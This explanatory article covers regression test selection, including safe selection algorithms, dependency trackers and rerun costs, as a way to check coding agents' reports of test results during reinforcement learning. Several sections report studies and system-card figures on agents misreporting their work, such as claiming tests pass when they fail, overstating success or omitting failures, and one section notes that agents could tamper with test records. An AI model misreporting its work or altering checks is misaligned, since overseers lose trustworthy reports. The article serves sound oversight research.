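# Regression Test Selection and Sampling for Checking Agents' Claims about Test Results

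## Claims about test results and the cost of rerunning every test

A test suite is a program's collection of automated checks. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a date parser might feed it "3 March 2024" and fail unless the month comes back as 3. When programmers change the code, they rerun existing tests to check that they haven't broken something that used to work. Tests used this way are called regression tests. Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, use "retest-all" for the simplest policy, which is to run every test after every change. Suites grow along with the software, and retest-all eventually becomes impractical. Researchers were looking for ways to run fewer tests long before language models wrote code.

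The problem has returned with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. They learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a programming task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At the end of an attempt, the agent usually writes a short report, often with a sentence such as "all tests pass" or "these two tests still fail". Such a sentence is a test claim, and it is a false claim if it does not match what the tests return on the submitted code. A full rerun, which runs every test in the suite, would settle most test claims. A partial rerun takes less computation but may skip the one failing test.

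### From test run to reward

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request with a code repository and two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. If the date parser wrongly rejects 29 February, a test that feeds it 29 February 2024 is fail-to-pass. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and should still pass afterwards, like the 3 March test above. When the agent submits, the pipeline captures its edits as a patch, applies the patch to the original repository and runs both sets of tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

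One complete attempt is a rollout: the agent reads the report about 29 February, edits the parser, submits. A group is a set of rollouts at the same task, say eight separate attempts at that bug. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, judges each rollout against its own group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

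which many implementations then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that rollout more likely, a negative one less likely. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, stretches these to +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

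Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes training an open coding agent, used a variant. The team dropped the division because it distorts the weight of easy and hard tasks, and compared each rollout with the average of the others. This gives +0.86 and −0.29 in the example.

### Whether the patch works and whether the report is true

A test run after submission can help decide both the task reward, which depends on whether the patch works, and a claim check, which depends on whether the agent's report is true. The two are easy to confuse. An agent that fixes nothing and writes "the two 29 February tests still fail", when exactly those two fail, passes the claim check but earns no task reward. The reverse also happens. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can report unfinished work accurately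 and finished work inaccurately.

A reward based only on the patch does not distinguish reports that admit failure from reports that falsely claim success. Suppose that three of the six failed rollouts in the example admit the failure and three write "all tests pass". All six get −0.25. Training discourages whatever led to the bad patch but does not separately discourage the false claim. The problem is worse if another part of the reward comes from a model that reads the report. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work.

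If the run that sets the task reward already covers every test the agent's claim is about, checking the claim takes almost no extra compute, because a program only has to compare the claim with the results. The check takes more compute when the reward run leaves out some of those tests.

### What would refute each kind of claim

| Claim | What refutes it | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | One failing test | The submitted code and a test that fails on it |
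| "I ran the tests" | A command log with no test run in it | The log; a rerun is no help |
| "Only test X fails" | Another failing test, or X passing | Test X and the rest of the suite |
| "No regressions" | A test that passed before the change and fails now | Results from before and after |

A single failure refutes the claim "all tests pass", but confirming it requires rerunning every test. "Only test X fails" also takes a full rerun to confirm, though the checker can quickly run X first. If X passes, the report is wrong, but the mistake may be innocent, since the agent could have fixed X after its last test run without noticing.

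Checking a claim of "no regressions" requires a baseline, because many repositories contain tests that were failing before the agent made any changes, and these failures count neither for nor against the claim. Other tests are what Yoo and Harman call obsolete, meaning that their expected result is no longer right because the specification has changed. When a task asks for new behaviour, an old test may therefore fail because the agent did what was asked. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in successive stages, agents that ended on a failing test usually dismissed the failure without checking whether it predated their changes.

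Rerunning the tests cannot show whether an agent that wrote "I ran the tests" had run them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce, an AI research organisation, told its model judge to search the record for a command that runs tests, and to treat the claim as unsupported if there is none. This search catches an agent that wrote "all tests pass" without running the suite and happened to be right. A full rerun would confirm that agent's claim, so a trainer who wants to discourage guessing needs the record as well.

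A claim check also has to run the tests the agent was talking about. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, includes an attempt in which the agent reported that its one test passed, but none of the three hidden tests passed. That report may well have been accurate. Fail-to-pass tests are often hidden from the agent during the attempt, so a checker that used them to refute "all tests pass" would penalize the agent for a claim it never made.

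### Why the agent's own log falls short

If the training system has recorded every command and its output, reading the log takes less work than rerunning the tests, but even a genuine log can fail to support the agent's claim.

The most common mistake is to change the code after testing it. An agent runs the suite, sees it pass, tidies up one more function and submits, so the passing result in the log is for an earlier version of the code. Yang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in 12 of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In one of them, an agent reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that showed an older commit.

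A claim can also cover more than the agent checked. The agent may have run only one test file out of two hundred, or filtered the output before reading it. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered the output of Biome, a code checker, to the lines containing "Checked", saw that Biome had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". Biome can print that summary line even when it finds errors, and a later run found one.

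Some of the tests an agent reports on are ones it wrote itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. Such tests are poor evidence about the patch, even when the agent reports their results honestly. In *FeatureArc*, agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Right after a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden ones.

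Agents also leave things out of their reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, showing it either the agent's reports or the full record of the agent's work. The model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly with the reports alone and 92.7% with the full record. In one of their examples, the agent never reported a failed test run from earlier in the session. A rerun would not reveal that failure either if the agent had since fixed the fault.

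The log is still worth keeping because it is the only evidence for or against the claim "I ran the tests", and comparing the time of the last test run with the time of the last edit takes almost no effort.

### How often agents misreport test results

No laboratory has published a rate of false test claims during training. The nearest figure is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used a classifier to flag reinforcement learning episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of environments, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models, down from 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Because the classifier covers all kinds of self-report and flags only clear-cut cases, these figures are best read as a lower bound on misreporting in general.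 In a training step of 512 rollouts, 0.18% is about one flagged report and 0.59% is about three.

Models do much worse in situations likely to elicit dishonesty. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic took coding transcripts with visible failures, such as failing tests, and asked models to summarise the work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so far less. The evaluators had picked transcripts in which the original model misled the user, so the result doesn't measure how often such situations arise.

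Studies of real use report widely different rates of misreporting by coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work, sometimes by claiming that tests had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise. The share of episodes involving misreporting grew over time, though the growth is not statistically significant for editor and command-line sessions taken separately. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. Transluce, working largely from the same public collection of conversations, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of that collection's sessions. The gap between 37% and 1.8% comes mostly from different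 definitions. Yang and colleagues included any claim that went beyond its evidence, on any subject, whereas Transluce's "severe" label required flagrant conduct or serious consequences.

Only 21 of the 339 admitted claims misreported the outcome of a check, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. Inventing a test run seems even rarer. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the two agents whose commands the author could parse, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, counted runs with any of three reporting faults, one of which was claiming that tests passed without running any. Gemini CLI committed one of the three faults in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did. This evidence suggests that a claim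 check will more often find an overstated real result than an invented one.

### What a full rerun costs

DeepSWE gives the numbers for a real training run. Each step took 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 512 rollouts, every one in its own container (an isolated copy of the software environment). Together AI capped each test run at 5 minutes to speed up training, where the official evaluation on SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for such agents, allows 30. The ceilings per step are therefore

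- 512 × 5 minutes ≈ 43 container-hours under the training limit
- 512 × 30 minutes = 256 container-hours under the official limit

Over the 200 steps that Together AI reports, the maximums for the two limits are about 8,500 and 51,200 container-hours. Actual compute time would be lower, because many suites finish well within either limit.

The delay may matter more than the cost of the machines. The containers run in parallel, so with enough processors a full rerun delays a step by at most half an hour. That is long compared with the steps themselves, which lasted about 43 minutes each if the 200 steps filled the six-day run. Expensive graphics processors could sit idle for much of the extra wait. Running many containers at once can also fail. Thousands of simultaneous containers from several experiments crashed the team's container software before the team moved to a system that spreads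 them over many machines.

DeepSWE's reward used only part of the test suite. A patch earned 1 if it passed "a selected sample of tests" from both the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass sets within the time limit, and Together AI doesn't explain how it chose the sample. Other training systems also score patches on a fixed subset. Running a subset can refute the claim that all tests pass but cannot confirm it. DeepSWE also gave a reward of 0 when the tests ran out of time. Treating a timeout as a failure is tolerable in a task reward but would be a mistake in a claim check, because a test that never finished has returned no result and so cannot refute the claim.

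### Selection, prioritisation and minimisation

Yoo and Harman divide the methods for saving effort on a test suite into three families, which people often confuse. In their notation, P is the program, P′ is the changed version and T is the test suite.

Prioritisation orders the tests of T to optimise some measure, such as how early the first failure occurs. It removes no tests, and the tester may stop at any point. If the claim "all tests pass" is false, a good order reaches a failing test quickly and the run can end there. Ordering does not save time when the claim is true, because confirming it requires running every test.

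Minimisation looks for a smaller test suite that still meets a list of requirements, such as executing every branch of the code. Finding the smallest such suite is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so practical tools use approximations. Minimisation is usually used to delete redundant tests permanently. However, a test that is redundant under these requirements may still be the only one that exposes a given fault, because two tests can execute the same branches with different inputs. If a tool deletes that test, rerunning the remaining suite will not find the fault.

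Selection, as Yoo and Harman use the term, picks a subset of T for testing P′ based on what changed. If the patch touches only the date parser, a selection tool runs the tests that call the parser and skips the rest for that patch only. Drawing tests at random also yields a temporary subset, but it ignores the change, so it falls outside their definition and needs a different justification. The argument for selection relies on a distinction that Yoo and Harman take from earlier work by Leung and White, under which only tests that execute changed code need rerunning. How much a selected subset can establish about a claim depends on whether a tool can identify those tests without error.

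## Safe selection: when a skipped test cannot hide a failure

*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) explains when a tool can skip tests without missing a fault. The problem is to choose which subset of a test suite T to run on P′, the modified version of a program P. When a trainer checks an agent's claims, P is the repository as the agent received it, P′ is the repository with the agent's patch, and T is the project's test suite.

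Take this eight-line function, which returns the number of days in a month:

```
1  def days(month, year):
2      if month == 2:
3          if year % 4 == 0:
4              return 29
5          return 28
6      if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
7          return 30
8      return 31
```

The function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. An agent tries to fix the bug by changing line 3 to `if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0:`, which corrects 1900 but breaks 2000. All four tests in the suite passed on P.

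| Test | Expected | Lines run on P | Result on P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 29 | 2, 3, 4 | Passes |
| February 2023 | 28 | 2, 3, 5 | Passes |
| February 2000 | 29 | 2, 3, 4 | Fails (returns 28) |
| April 2024 | 30 | 2, 6, 7 | Passes |

### Reaching a change and revealing it

A test is fault-revealing if it makes P′ produce an output that is wrong under the specification. It is modification-revealing if P and P′ produce different outputs on it. It is modification-traversing if it runs new or modified code in P′, or if it ran code in P that the change deleted. The February 2000 test is all three. The tests for 2024 and 2023 are only modification-traversing, because they run line 3 but produce the same output as before. The April test is none of the three.

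Rothermel and Harrold show that every fault-revealing test is modification-revealing, and every modification-revealing test is modification-traversing, if P gave the right output on every test, the suite contains no obsolete tests, and only the code differs between the two runs. The first holds because P's output was right, so any wrong output from P′ must differ from it. The second holds because a program that runs the same statements on the same input in the same environment gives the same output. A tool that selects every modification-traversing test therefore selects every test that can expose a fault.

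Safe selection looks for modification-traversing tests, which reach changed code, because no algorithm can identify the fault-revealing or modification-revealing tests in general. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) equates finding a modification-revealing test with deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which is undecidable. A checker could run the tests on both versions under a time limit and compare the outputs, but selection is meant to avoid that full rerun. Determining whether a test reaches changed code is easier, because a record of the test's execution on P provides most of the necessary information. Even this problem is PSPACE-hard, so researchers do not expect an efficient method to solve it exactly in every case. However, an efficient method can find every modification-traversing test if it sometimes selects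 a few others as well.

### How to judge a selection method

Rothermel and Harrold compare methods on four measures. One is inclusiveness, the percentage of modification-revealing tests that a method selects. If a suite has eight such tests and a method selects two, the method is 25% inclusive for that suite. A method is safe if it is 100% inclusive for every program, modified version and suite, so missing one modification-revealing test on one program proves a method unsafe.

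Some tests cannot reveal the change, and precision is the percentage of these that the method omits. A method that omits 33 of 44 such tests is 75% precise. On the leap-year patch, selecting the three February tests is 100% inclusive but only 33% precise, because it omits one of the three tests that give the same answer as before. Because of the undecidability result, no method can be both safe and 100% precise.

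Efficiency refers to the time and storage that selection requires. Selection is worthwhile only if choosing the subset takes fewer resources than running the tests it leaves out. Some of the work can be done before anyone is waiting for a result. This helps in reinforcement learning because every attempt at a task starts from the same P. A trainer can record what each test does on P once, then reuse the record for all eight attempts in a group and whenever the task comes back.

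Generality is the range of programs, changes and testing set-ups that a method can handle. A method that fails when a patch adds an `if` statement is of little use for checking agents' claims.

### Walking the two programs together

Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997) gives an algorithm that finds the modification-traversing tests without running P′. The algorithm works on control-flow graphs, which have a node for each statement and an edge for each step the program can take from one statement to the next. An `if` node has two outgoing edges, labelled true and false. In the example, the true edge from line 2 leads to line 3 and the false edge leads to line 6.

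1. Run every test on P and record which edges it crosses.
2. Build the graphs of P and P′, and start at the entry of both.
3. For each edge leaving the current node in P, find the edge with the same label in P′. Compare the text of the two statements that these edges lead to, ignoring extra white space.
4. If the texts match, move to that pair of statements and repeat from step 3, unless the walk has already visited the pair.
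5. If they differ, mark the edge in P, select every test that crossed it, and go no further along that branch.

On the leap-year patch, the walk first reaches line 2, which is the same in both versions. Along the true edge, line 3 differs between P and P′, so the algorithm marks the edge from line 2 to line 3 and selects the three tests that crossed it: February 2024, February 2023 and February 2000. It doesn't compare lines 4 and 5. Along the false edge, lines 6, 7 and 8 all match and the walk reaches the exit without selecting anything, so the algorithm skips the April test. If the agent had changed only line 4, the walk would have continued through line 3 and marked the edge from line 3 to line 4, and the algorithm would have skipped the February 2023 test too.

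The algorithm can stop at the first difference without missing a test it should select. Up to that point, the test does the same thing in both versions, so the record from P still shows where it goes in P′. After that point, the record can't be relied on, but the algorithm has already selected the test.

The walk also catches deleted code, which many earlier methods missed. Rothermel and Harrold show this with a function that averages the numbers in a file and three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (which should give an error), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The new version adds a statement to the error branch and wrongly drops one from the loop that reads the numbers. The algorithm selects the −1 test and the 1-2-3 test. Many of the other methods they list omit one of these tests.

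For whole programs, when the walk reaches a function call, it enters the function and compares its two versions in the same way. If every route through the function meets a change, the algorithm has already selected every test that enters it and need not look beyond the call. Variable declarations get a node of their own, because changing a number's type from 16 bytes to 8 can break a test that runs no other changed line. The drawback is that when a declaration changes, the algorithm selects every test that enters the function, including tests that never use the variable.

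In the worst case, the running time grows with the number of tests times the lengths of both programs. In every case Rothermel and Harrold met in practice, the running time grew only with the number of tests times the length of the shorter program.

### Why the skipped test must still pass

The core argument, which Ball (1998) makes in *On the Limit of Control Flow Analysis for Regression Test Selection*, is that if a test follows a complete path through P, and P′ contains the identical path, then the test follows that path in P′ too and the program behaves the same.

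The April test crossed no marked edge, so the lines it ran on P are still in P′, with the same text and in the same order. Given the same input and surroundings, P′ therefore runs those lines and returns 30. The test passed on P, so 30 was the right answer before the change, and it still is, because the patch was not meant to alter the length of April.

Rothermel and Harrold outline a proof that their algorithm selects every modification-traversing test, and safety follows from the nesting. Palmskog, Celik and Gligoric (2020) made this kind of reasoning more rigorous in *Practical Machine-Checked Formalization of Change Impact Analysis*, which uses a proof assistant to verify the wider task of finding which components a change affects. But such proofs depend on premises, each of which can fail in practice.

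#### The results on P are known and correct

Suppose the original line 6 had left out month 11, so a November test expecting 30 was already failing on P. The agent edits line 3 but not line 6. The November test crosses no marked edge, so the algorithm skips it. Every selected test could then pass, but the claim "all tests pass" would be false because the November test still fails.

Fail-to-pass tests violate this premise by design, since they must fail on P. For example, a test might expect 28 days for February 1900. P returns 29 and a correct patch returns 28, so the test reveals the modification without revealing a fault. A checker should run such tests whether or not the selection algorithm picks them.

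#### Obsolete tests are gone

Rothermel and Harrold count a test as obsolete if its expected output is out of date or its input is no longer valid for P′. Suppose the task also asks for an error when the month is 13, and an old test expects `days(13, 2024)` to return 31. If the agent leaves out that part of the task, the old test takes the same path as before, so selection skips it, and it would pass if rerun. The code is wrong under the new specification, but no selected test shows the error.

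A check of "all tests pass" is still valid in this case, because the claim is about what the tests return, and the old test does return a pass. But the premise matters if someone wants to conclude that the patch is correct.

Obsolete tests make up a large share of the failures that follow real changes. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) searched the histories of Python libraries for tests that passed before a commit, were not edited in it, and failed afterwards, and found none among 1,005 candidates. These projects run their tests automatically and reject changes that break one, so developers have to fix the code or rewrite the test. Anand then ran the old versions of the tests on the new code, ten times each, and 184 of 10,369 tests failed. In those cases, the developers had changed the behaviour and updated the expected results to match. An agent's patch has not passed such a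 check, so the history of accepted changes probably understates how often agents break tests that are still valid.

#### Nothing but the code differs

Rothermel and Harrold call this condition controlled regression testing. In their counterexample, a program moved to a computer with less memory can fail tests that touch no changed code. They also list programs that behave differently from run to run, dependence on the time, and contact with the outside world. For example, a test that calls `days(2, current_year)` and expects a result of 29 will pass in 2024 and fail in 2025, even if nobody edits the code.

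An agent can break the condition without meaning to. Suppose it installs a newer version of a library to get one test working. If the algorithm compares only the project's own files, it won't detect the change in tests that depend on the library. Rerunning only some of the tests can also break the condition, because a test may rely on a file that a skipped test would have created. Flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, break the condition even when the checker changes nothing.

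Rothermel and Harrold think the premise is still useful despite this. They argue that if a tester cannot reproduce a behaviour reliably, a full rerun may not test it either, and that it is better to control the conditions. This is easier now than in 1996. Training systems already start each attempt in a fresh container, and a checker can run the tests on P and P′ in the same container image, with the same library versions and a fixed clock.

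Recent researchers often report safety as a measured rate. In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) tested a selection tool for Python on 500 commits from ten projects and found that it selected every affected test file for 99.6% of the commits. They count a test file as affected if it runs changed code, whether or not its test results change. By the 1996 definition, a tool is unsafe only if it misses a test whose output changed. The files missed in the other two commits therefore don't prove this tool unsafe, and missing them may do no harm in claim checking.

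### How much the algorithm saved

Rothermel and Harrold built two versions of their tool for C programs. DejaVu1 compares single functions and DejaVu2 compares whole programs. They first tried both on seven small programs, each with 141 to 512 lines and 1,054 to 5,542 tests. Researchers at Siemens had produced 132 faulty versions of these programs by planting realistic bugs, mostly one-line changes. Rothermel and Harrold then used *player*, a 49,316-line part of the internet game Empire, with five real modified versions. Because *player* had no test suite, they wrote 1,035 tests from its user documentation.

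| Subject | Share of tests selected by DejaVu2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small programs, average | 55.6% | 4% to 53%, depending on the program |
| *replace* (best of the seven) | 43.3% | 53%, or 9 min 17 s |
| *schedule2* (worst of the seven) | 93.6% | 4%, or 28 s |
| *player*, average of five versions | 4.8% | 82% to 93%, or 4 h 39 min to 5 h 37 min |

The times include the analysis, which took at most 22 seconds on the small programs. For *player*, the analysis time is estimated at no more than 25 minutes, because the analysis tools could handle only 85% of the functions.

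Comparing single functions was much less useful. For 21 of 41 functions, DejaVu1 selected every test for every modified version. When that happens, selection takes longer than rerunning the full suite, because the tester must also run the analysis.

The averages also combine very different results for changes to the same program. For *replace*, DejaVu2 selected as few as 52 tests or as many as all 5,542, depending on the version compared. Rothermel and Harrold attribute the variation to the program's structure, the location of the change and how much code each test runs. *Player* was well suited to selection in all three respects. It waits for a command and calls the routine for that command, so a test of one command doesn't need to run the code for most others. A library in which every test runs the same start-up code would behave more like *schedule2*, and a change to that code would cause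 the whole suite to be selected.

### Most tests that reach a change still pass

A safe subset is usually far larger than the set of failing tests. In one faulty version of *replace*, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests reached the change, and only three exposed the fault. A method that keeps one test per changed piece of code would have had a 0.064% chance of picking one of the three. In another version, 302 of the 1,012 tests that reached the change exposed the fault, which raises the chance to 29.8%. The Siemens researchers kept only bugs that between three and 350 tests could detect, so the first case is as hard as their rules allowed. Even so, a checker that runs only part of a safe subset to save more time loses the guarantee, and the chance of detection can fall almost to zero.

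Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selects some tests unnecessarily because it compares text. Restructuring a function without changing what it computes alters the text, so the algorithm selects tests that cannot fail. It selects other unnecessary tests because of how the walk works. In Ball's example, every test passes through a check C. The new version has a copy of C in each branch of an earlier `if` and changes what follows only one copy. Tests that take the unchanged branch behave exactly as before, but the algorithm selects them because it marks both exits from C, and every test left C by one of them. Ball describes a variant that skips these tests and needs no more computation in the worst case. Rothermel and Harrold never encountered this pattern in their experiments, so comparing text probably causes more of the unnecessary runs.

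Anand tested pytest-testmon, a tool that records which lines each test runs, on current Python code. In a sample where Anand had set the share of failing tests at a quarter, the tool selected 316 tests, of which 131 failed. At the natural rate of about 18 failures per thousand tests, only 3.7% of the tests it selected would fail. The tool caught every failing test for which it had data, and the 20 it missed were all tests for which it gave no verdict. Anand counted a missing verdict as a prediction that the test would still pass, but a claim checker should run the test instead.

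### From a passing subset to a claim about the whole suite

Suppose the agent submits the faulty leap-year patch and writes "all tests pass". Rerunning the three selected tests exposes the failure for February 2000 and refutes the claim. If the agent instead gets the rule right and all three pass, the checker still has to infer the skipped April test's result from its earlier result on P. If that earlier result is wrong or missing, the safety argument does not show whether the April test passes.

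So the checker should not rely on the agent's own log of the earlier run. The record of which edges each test crossed needs the same protection as the results, because an agent that can alter it can make an affected test look unaffected. The trainer should run the full suite on the original repository before the attempt begins, and keep the results and edge records where the agent cannot write to them. The checker should then compare the final patched code with that original, however many intermediate versions the agent went through.

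With a trusted run in hand, and the other conditions met, each test falls into one of four cases.

| Result on P in the trusted run | Crosses a marked edge? | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | No | It still passes, with no rerun |
| Failed | No | It still fails, so "all tests pass" is false |
| Passed or failed | Yes | Nothing until it reruns the test |
| No result, or no edge record | Unknown | Nothing until it runs the test |

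In the second row, a checker can refute a claim without running anything on the agent's code. The last row covers every test that the agent wrote or edited, because earlier results don't apply to new or edited tests. Agents change test files often enough that this case routinely adds work for the checker.

Safe selection is best suited to checking claims of "no regressions". Under the three premises, every test that passed on P and fails on P′ crosses a marked edge, so the checker can rerun only the selected tests that passed on P.

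Whether this saves compute depends on how much the trusted runs use. At the official 30-minute limit, full reruns for one DeepSWE training step would take up to 256 container-hours. One trusted run for each of the step's 64 tasks takes up to 32 container-hours, somewhat more with edge recording, but is needed only the first time a task appears. If selection then shortened each rerun by 82%, the smallest saving on *player*, the reruns would take about 46 container-hours and the whole step 78. With the 4% saving on *schedule2*, the reruns would take about 246 container-hours and the whole step 278, which is more than rerunning everything.

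## Dependency tracking and learned prediction in working systems

Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm needs a record of the control-flow edges each test crosses. Most tools in daily use keep a coarser record, such as a list of the files each test loads. This takes less time to collect, but any change to a file selects every test that loaded it. Other tools record nothing and read the dependencies from the source code or build instructions. These methods are generally called test impact analysis.

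### Record, compare, run, update

Suppose a repository contains three source files and three test files. On the first full run, a tracker records what each test file loads.

| Test file | Source files it loads |
|---|---|
| `test_days.py` | `days.py` |
| `test_parser.py` | `parser.py`, `days.py` |
| `test_format.py` | `format.py` |

The tracker then goes through the same steps for every patch:

1. List the files that the patch changes. Say it changes only `days.py`.
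2. Find the tests whose records include a changed file. Here these are `test_days.py` and `test_parser.py`.
3. Run those tests and skip `test_format.py`.
4. Update the records of the tests that ran. If the patch made `days.py` load `format.py`, both tests now depend on `format.py` too, and a later change to that file has to select them.

In a company's repository, each change builds on the one before, so a missed update can cause missed tests later. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem, because every attempt at a task starts from the same version of the code.

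Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues (2018) describe Facebook's testing system in *Predictive Test Selection* and treat every method based on recorded runs as approximate. They argue that even a small change can alter a program's behaviour in any way, so an old run cannot show what a test will do on the new code. This objection holds when the record is incomplete or describes an older version than the one the patch started from. It is weaker when the record is complete and current because, by the safety argument, a test can leave its old path only after it reaches something that changed, and selection based on that record would already include any such test.

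### Four ways to find the dependencies

Ekstazi tracks the dependencies of Java tests by file. The Java compiler turns each class into a separate file of bytecode, the instructions that the Java virtual machine runs, and Ekstazi records which of these files each test needs. It ignores debugging information when it compares two versions of a file, so if only the layout of the code changes, Ekstazi doesn't select any tests.

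*An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues, 2016) evaluated Ekstazi on 985 revisions of 22 open-source Java projects. On average, Ekstazi selected 20.6% of the tests, and analysis, test runs and recording together took 68.2% of the time of a full rerun. The saving varied widely between projects. On Commons Math, whose suite takes 109 seconds, Ekstazi took only 20.6% of the full time. On five projects, all with suites of under five seconds, it was slower than rerunning everything. A long suite did not guarantee a large saving, since Ekstazi saved only 3% on HikariCP, whose suite takes 80 seconds.

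A trainer records once per task, so the average without recording, 64.0%, is more relevant for training. At that rate, DeepSWE's maximum of 256 container-hours per step would fall to about 164, plus the recording runs for new tasks.

Static tracking doesn't need recorded runs. *STARTS* (Legunsen, Shi and Marinov, 2017) presents a static tool that tracks dependencies between classes. The tool builds a graph with an edge wherever one class mentions another or inherits from it, then selects every test with a path to a changed class. Some of these tests never reach the change. For example, a test may call one method of a class while a different method of that class uses the changed code. Ekstazi would skip this test, but the static tool selects it.

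In the 2016 study by Legunsen and colleagues, class-level static selection picked 29.4% of the tests and took 65.3% of the time needed to run them all, slightly less than Ekstazi took. *An empirical comparison of four Java-based regression test selection techniques* also found that STARTS selects more tests than Ekstazi. In only 0.2% of the revisions in the 2016 study, the static method omitted tests that Ekstazi selected, but in one revision of HikariCP it omitted all of them. The study used only revisions on which the project's test command succeeded, so the change might have affected the omitted tests, but none of them was a missed failure.

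Legunsen and colleagues found that a finer static analysis, which traced calls between methods instead of references between classes, did worse. The analysis and tests together took almost seven times as long as a full rerun, and the analysis omitted tests in 10.6% of revisions. Such an analysis often cannot determine for certain which class an object belongs to, and hence which method a call will run. It can also miss calls unless it follows them through outside libraries. On one small project, including the libraries raised the total time from about four times that of a full rerun to 813 times.

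*Scaling Regression Testing to Large Software Systems* (Orso, Shi and Harrold, 2004) combines a coarse analysis with a fine one. The coarse stage collects the changed classes, their parent and child classes, and every class that mentions any of these. The fine stage walks the control-flow graphs much as Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm does, but only within the collected classes.

Their example shows why collecting only the changed classes is not enough. A method in class B calls `foo` on an object that may belong to class SuperA or to its child class A. A inherits `foo` from SuperA until a programmer gives A its own version. The call in B may then run different code, even though nobody has edited B. Because the coarse stage also collects B, the fine stage can select exactly the tests that make this call with an object whose `foo` has changed.

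Orso and colleagues tried the method on two program-analysis tools, Jaba and Daikon, and on JBoss, a Java server with 532,000 lines of code. On JBoss, the coarse stage kept 3% to 23% of the classes, which cut the analysis time from 7–11 minutes to 17–133 seconds. For one JBoss version, the two stages selected 11 of 639 tests, while the coarse stage alone would have selected 284. The method saved 18.9% of testing time on Jaba, 35.7% on Daikon and 62.5% on JBoss. These figures include the analysis but not the recording of edges, which was done in a separate run. For one Jaba version that changed code on the program's main path, the method selected all 707 tests and took 1.7% longer than a full rerun.

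Large companies often keep all their code in one repository, where it is impractical to record which code every test runs. Facebook instead uses dependencies declared in its build system. Programmers divide the code into units called targets, and for each target they list its source files and the other targets it uses. Tracing these declarations backwards from a changed file identifies every test that could depend on it. According to Machalica and colleagues, this method misses no affected test, because the build system strictly isolates each target from anything not declared for it.

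But the method selects far too many tests, because a change to a low-level library selects the tests of every product that uses it. Facebook's *Predictive test selection*, a blog post about the same system, reports that each change to the mobile code selects up to a quarter of all tests on average. *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (Vasic, Parvez and colleagues, 2017) measured the benefit of tracking dependencies by file instead of by module. A Microsoft build system already skipped tests whose modules had not changed, and adding a version of Ekstazi for .NET cut the testing time of one Microsoft project by a further 65.26%.

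| Method | What it tracks | Time saved | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstazi | Class files a test used | 32% on average, with recording | Code in other languages, and routes a test takes only on some runs |
| Class-level static selection, as in STARTS | Classes that the code mentions | 35% on average | Classes that the program picks by name while running |
| Orso and colleagues | Classes, then control-flow edges | 19%, 36% and 63% on three programs, without recording | Undeclared uses of such classes, and changes to libraries or the Java version |
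| Build graph at Facebook | Build targets | No time figure; runs up to a quarter of tests | Anything outside the build, such as a live service |

The first two savings come from the same projects and are comparable. The others come from different programs.

### Dependencies that trackers commonly miss

A tracker can select a test only if the tracker's record or graph connects that test to the change, and several common kinds of dependency leave no such connection.

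- Configuration: a test may pass or fail depending on a setting in `pyproject.toml` or an environment variable. If the tracker covers only source code, a change to the setting selects nothing.
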